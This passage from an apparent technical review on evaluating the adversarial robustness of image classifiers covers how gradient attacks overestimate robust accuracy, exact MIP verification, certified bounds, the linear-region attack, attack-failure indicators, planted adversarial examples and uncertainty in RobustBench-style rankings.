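A factorial study would vary each feature independently. For example, researchers could train networks with and without label smoothing, with ReLU or k-Winners-Take-All activations, and with ordinary or adversarial training, for eight combinations in all. Varying the logit scale requires no further training, since multiplying a trained network's logits by a positive constant doesn't change its decisions. Ma and colleagues used a small version of this design to test label smoothing, with two training methods and two kinds of label.

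The TRADES results show that the amount of masking can vary widely between random seeds under identical settings, so each combination would need several networks. Five seeds per combination would mean 40 networks, each tested at three or four logit scales with cross-entropy, the margin loss, targeted DLR and Square Attack. The margin and DLR losses should give nearly the same result at every scale, which would provide a check on the experiment. If label smoothing misleads attacks only by changing the scale of the logits, restoring the original scale should remove its effect. If the effect remains, smoothing must also change the relations between the classes or their gradients, and the study could then test whether this happens with both activations and both training methods.

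## How far the best estimates are from the truth

Strong attacks now give similar results on leading CIFAR-10 networks, but attacks with similar results can all overestimate robustness. On a CIFAR-10 network with max-margin adversarial training, Croce and Hein measured 50.12% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 50.26% under Auto-PGD with the untargeted DLR loss, a difference of 14 images in 10,000. The full AutoAttack suite reduced robust accuracy to 41.44%, so both attacks had overestimated it by more than eight percentage points. Both used the same search method, and neither targeted particular wrong classes.

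No attack can reveal what every attack misses. That takes a lower bound on true robust accuracy, which has to come from a proof.

### Exact verification

If we knew which of a network's ReLU units were active, the logits would be linear functions of the pixels, and finding the worst image in the allowed box would be easy. Mixed-integer programming treats each unit's state as an unknown that can only be 0 or 1. Suppose that a unit's input v can range from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive. Its output h then has to satisfy

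h ≥ 0, h ≥ v, h ≤ u·s and h ≤ v − l(1 − s), where s is 0 or 1

h must equal v when s is 1 and zero when s is 0. For each wrong class i, a solver looks for the allowed image that maximises z_i − z_y. If every maximum is negative, the network is robust on that image. If any is positive, the solver has found an adversarial example. A solver that finishes on every test image therefore gives the true robust accuracy.

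The difficulty is the number of combinations. A unit whose input keeps the same sign throughout the box needs no choice, but each of the others doubles the number of cases. With 77 undecided units, there are 2^77 combinations, or about 1.5 × 10^23. Solvers can rule out most of them in groups, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially. Larger networks have more units (one of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks has nearly 2.9 million), and a larger ε leaves more of them undecided.

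### Certified lower bounds

A certified bound avoids this search by solving an easier problem. One common method lets s take any value between 0 and 1, which allows some outputs that the real network can't produce. If none of the allowed outputs is a mistake, the image is certainly robust. If one is a mistake, the real network may still be unable to produce it, so the image isn't certified. The share of certified images is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

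An invented network shows how the bound can be too low. Two hidden units, with outputs h_1 and h_2, both receive the input x, which ranges from −1 to +1. The correct class leads by 0.4 − h_1 + h_2. The two outputs are always equal, so the lead stays at 0.4, and exact verification would prove the input robust. The looser problem lets the outputs vary separately. At x = 0, each can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, so the lead can fall to 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and the proof fails. In a deep network, this slack accumulates across layers and grows with ε.

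Researchers can train a network to keep the slack small, but this usually makes the network less robust. Lee and Chandrakasan attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained this way for ε = 8/255, and its accuracy fell to 22.86%. A network with standard adversarial training keeps 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same ε. That figure is only an upper bound, but the difference helps explain why the leading networks lack useful certificates, which means nobody can put a tight limit on the remaining error in their estimates.

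### Networks with a known lower bound

AutoAttack's estimate was very close to the true robust accuracy of an MNIST network by Zhang and colleagues. The estimate was 93.96% and the verified lower bound is 93.32%, so AutoAttack overestimated robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points, or 64 images in 10,000.

Square Attack was mostly responsible for the lower estimate, leaving 93.97% robust accuracy by itself. Auto-PGD left 95.32% with cross-entropy and 94.88% with the targeted DLR loss. These two figures differ by 0.44 points, but even the lower one was at least 0.92 points too high, so the evaluation needed a different kind of attack rather than another that gave a similar result.

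Lee and Chandrakasan compared PGD with lower bounds for four networks, using the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues. They ran PGD with and without their corrections for near-zero losses, switching units and slow convergence. The figures are percentages:

| Network | ε | Lower bound | PGD | Corrected PGD | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | 0.4 | 52.40 (exact) | 54.96 | 54.09 | 1.69 |
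| MNIST-B | 0.3 | 75.81 | 78.96 | 77.35 | 1.54 |
| CIFAR-A | 2/255 | 49.80 | 51.76 | 51.18 | 1.38 |
| CIFAR-B | 8/255 | 22.40 | 23.49 | 22.86 | 0.46 |

We know the exact value for MNIST-A, so this is a rare case where we can calculate the exact overestimation. Ordinary PGD overestimated robustness by 2.56 points, and the corrections removed only about a third of that error. For the other three networks, the true value lies between the lower bound and the corrected figure. The corrections for switching units helped most on MNIST, and those for near-zero losses helped most on CIFAR-10.

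Lee and Chandrakasan conclude that there may be other causes, or better corrections for the known ones. Their attack was also small by later standards, with five random starts and a total of 50 gradient computations on MNIST or 10 on CIFAR-10. A longer search might have closed more of the gap.

All five networks were trained to be verifiable. Such training favours networks whose outputs vary simply across the allowed box, which should also make them easier to attack accurately. Errors of one or two points on these networks are therefore weak evidence that errors on other networks are equally small.

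### An attack that moves between linear regions

Exact verification also suggests a way to build an attack. Fixing the state of every ReLU picks out a region of images in which the network is linear, and within one region the nearest adversarial example is the solution to a convex problem. Solving this problem in every region would give the exact answer, but there are far too many regions. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein search a random selection instead:

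1. Take a training image from another class, and move along the line between it and the original until reaching the decision boundary.
2. Choose a random point near the closest adversarial example found so far, usually on the side facing the original image.
3. Identify the linear region that contains this point, and skip it if the attack has already searched it.
4. Find the nearest adversarial example in the region, and keep it if it is closer to the original than the current best.
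5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 400 or 500 regions, then start again from a different training image.

The solver computes a lower bound on the distance within each region it searches, and abandons the region once this bound exceeds the smallest distance found so far. The attack still needs full access to the network, but it doesn't search by increasing a loss, so a misleading loss can't misdirect it.

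The most striking results come from Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which they had trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. Croce, Rauber and Hein attacked it under ℓ2 limits, using 500 test images. These are robust accuracies in per cent:

| ℓ2 limit | PGD, 10,000 starts | Carlini–Wagner attack | Linear-region attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 87.8 | 88.8 | 73.6 |
| 1.5 | 74.8 | 77.6 | 25.8 |
| 2.0 | 53.6 | 64.4 | 3.2 |
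| 2.5 | 24.8 | 53.8 | 0.4 |

At a limit of 1.5, the two older attacks gave estimates within three points of each other, but both estimates were at least 49 points too high. Using more varied attacks didn't remove the whole error either. An earlier study ran 11 attacks on the same network and kept the best result for each image, which still left 35%.

Gradient-based attacks can also overestimate the robustness of networks trained for certificates when the perturbations are of a type the networks weren't trained against. On an MNIST network trained with Wong and Kolter's method against ℓ∞ perturbations, accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations of size up to 1.5 was 60.0% against PGD with 10,000 starts, but 47.8% against the linear-region attack.

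These tests used a different norm from the one in training, and PGD took only 40 steps of fixed size from each starting point. The attacks' results were much closer together on CIFAR-10. On the three smaller networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the linear-region attack was at most 1.4 points above the best result, and the Carlini–Wagner attack at most 1.8. On Mądry and colleagues' large networks, PGD and the linear-region attack differed by at most three points, although that test covered only 100 images.

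The linear-region attack can also miss adversarial examples. On another MNIST network, it left 41.6% of images correctly classified, while PGD with many starts left only 36.6%. It is also slow, taking 150 hours for 500 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 18 hours for PGD at a single perturbation limit.

### Indicators of attack failure

When no lower bound is available, an evaluator can at least check whether the attack worked properly. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, propose six automatic checks:

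| Indicator | When it gives a warning | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or can't be computed | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | the loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at random points very close to the image | average the gradient |
| Silent success | the attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that fails | return the best image |
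| Incomplete optimisation | the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | more steps or a new step size |
| Transfer failure | the image fools a substitute model but not the defence | include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained failure | the attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | change the loss |

Silent success is a common programming fault. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

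They tested the indicators on seven defences with unreliable evaluations and on two networks with sound ones. At least one indicator flagged each of the seven unreliable evaluations, and none flagged the two sound ones. Repairing the seven evaluations reduced measured robust accuracy to 9% or less in every case. On k-Winners-Take-All, two indicators still gave warnings after the repairs had lowered accuracy from 67% to 9%. Those warnings were correct, because Tramèr and colleagues had brought the same defence's accuracy close to zero by using heavier averaging.

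The method gave correct results in all nine cases, which is encouraging. But Pintor and colleagues chose most of the flawed cases because other researchers had already exposed their faults, and the indicators test for known faults. Pintor and colleagues compare the method to software testing, which can find bugs but can't prove that none remain.

False alarms are harder to identify. Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on six leading defences, five of them from RobustBench. The unconstrained attack failed on two to five of ten images for each RobustBench network, and on all ten for the sixth network. They call all six evaluations unreliable but don't show a stronger attack that lowers any of the scores.

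Croce and Hein's results allow a partial check on two of the six. On max-margin training, where the warning appeared for two of ten images, Auto-PGD's figures were more than eight points above AutoAttack's, so the warning was correct. On a network trained with extra unlabelled images, the warning appeared for three or four of ten, but Auto-PGD's figures were only one to two points above AutoAttack's. LAFEAT later lowered AutoAttack's figure for that network by at most 0.17 points. Ten images are too few for a precise comparison, but the number of warnings clearly doesn't measure the error. An attack with no limit on perturbation size can get stuck far outside the small box of perturbations allowed at ε = 8/255.

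### Planting adversarial examples

A more demanding check gives the attack a problem with a known answer. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann and colleagues build one for each test image as follows:

1. Choose random points well inside the box of allowed images and others on its edge.
2. Run them all through the defended network, stopping before its last layer.
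3. Train a new last layer to put the inner points in one class and the edge points in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Rescale the new logits to the range of the old ones, so that the attack faces the same numerical conditions.
5. Run the original attack from the unaltered image, which belongs to the first class. Every edge point is an adversarial example, so a good attack should find one.

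An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. It should also clearly beat a random search with about the same number of tries, because otherwise the problem was too easy. The evaluator can make the problem harder by moving the decision boundary closer to the planted points. On the defence with the prototype conformity loss, FAB still succeeded every time as the problem got harder, while PGD and Auto-PGD began to fail. FAB was also by far the strongest of the three against the original defence.

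The check caught 11 of 13 flawed evaluations. Two of the 13 defences had not been broken before, so they are the best evidence that the method can find unknown faults. One was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues, for which the original attack found a planted example only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues traced this to layers that kept updating their statistics during the attack. After they froze those layers and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted example every time and cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defence was a detector, which the original attack had ignored. A new attack passed the check and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

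One of the two evaluations that wrongly passed had attacked the class the network predicted instead of the correct class. When the network was already wrong, the attack could correct its mistake. The planted problem always starts from a correct answer, so it can't expose this fault.

The other was the evaluation of feature scattering, where random search alone succeeded on more than 75% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that the planted problem was too easy. The test's design may also have contributed, because it has only two classes and a new last layer. An attack therefore can't fail by giving the wrong classes poor weights, which may be part of the problem on the real network. But the test did detect the faulty evaluation of adversarial interpolation, where cross-entropy fails in a similar way, so a new last layer doesn't hide every fault of this kind.

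Four of the 13 improved attacks also failed the check, even though they had broken the defences. These attacks may have been strong enough to refute the original claims but not the strongest possible. Zimmermann and colleagues report no results for a defence with a sound original evaluation, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

### Following the path of the attack

An evaluator might also hope to recognise a failed attack from the path PGD takes. In 2026, Durgule recorded these paths for three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. One network had ordinary training and two had adversarial training, one with ε = 0.1 and one with ε = 0.2. For 3,000 images per network, he tracked the loss, the similarity between successive gradients, and the step at which the network first misclassified the image.

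Stable gradients didn't indicate greater robustness. At the first step, the average gradient similarity was 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at ε = 0.2, where 1 means the same direction. Yet the second network was slightly more robust at ε = 0.1 and far more robust at ε = 0.2.

The two networks had similar average final losses under attacks at ε = 0.1 (0.388 and 0.440), as one would expect from their similar robust accuracies at that ε (72.98% and 75.26%). Durgule also argues that the loss is a poor guide, but does so by comparing these losses with the robust accuracies under attacks at ε = 0.2 (8.35% and 68.24%).

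In the study, the time of the first mistake separated the networks best. This result is partly circular, because robust accuracy counts the images that the network classifies correctly at every step. The study included neither AutoAttack nor an attack known to fail, so it doesn't show how often any of these measurements would detect overestimation. A smooth path can also lead to a poor local maximum.

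### Remaining error and rankings

Recent improvements in attacks have been small. Adding a second attack to PMA in 2024 gained at most 0.52 points, and the clear gains from T-MIFPE in 2025 were at most 0.19 points. Neither result covers networks released in 2026, and both compare attacks only with other attacks, so the true errors could be larger.

Changes of this size can affect a ranking, but mostly in the middle. When Croce and Hein's 25 CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 are ranked by AutoAttack, seven of the 24 neighbouring pairs are at most 0.52 points apart, and four of those are less than 0.2 points apart. The first network leads the second by 3.5 points, so a correction of half a point couldn't change which network ranks first.

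A better attack changes how two networks rank only if it lowers one's accuracy more than the other's. Under AutoAttack, sensible adversarial training had 34.22% accuracy and the next network, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, had 33.70%. LAFEAT lowered the first figure to 33.39%, which would reverse the order unless it also lowered the second by more than 0.31 points.

The original evaluations had distorted the ranking far more. Adversarial interpolation and a version of bilateral adversarial training had the highest published figures of the 25, at 68.7% and 66.9%. Under AutoAttack, they fell to 17th and 22nd, at 36.45% and 26.93%.

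Even a perfect attack would leave some close rankings uncertain. With 10,000 test images, the choice of images alone gives a robust accuracy near 50% a standard error of about half a percentage point. Testing two networks on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a lead of 0.1 or 0.2 points may still disappear on a new set of images.
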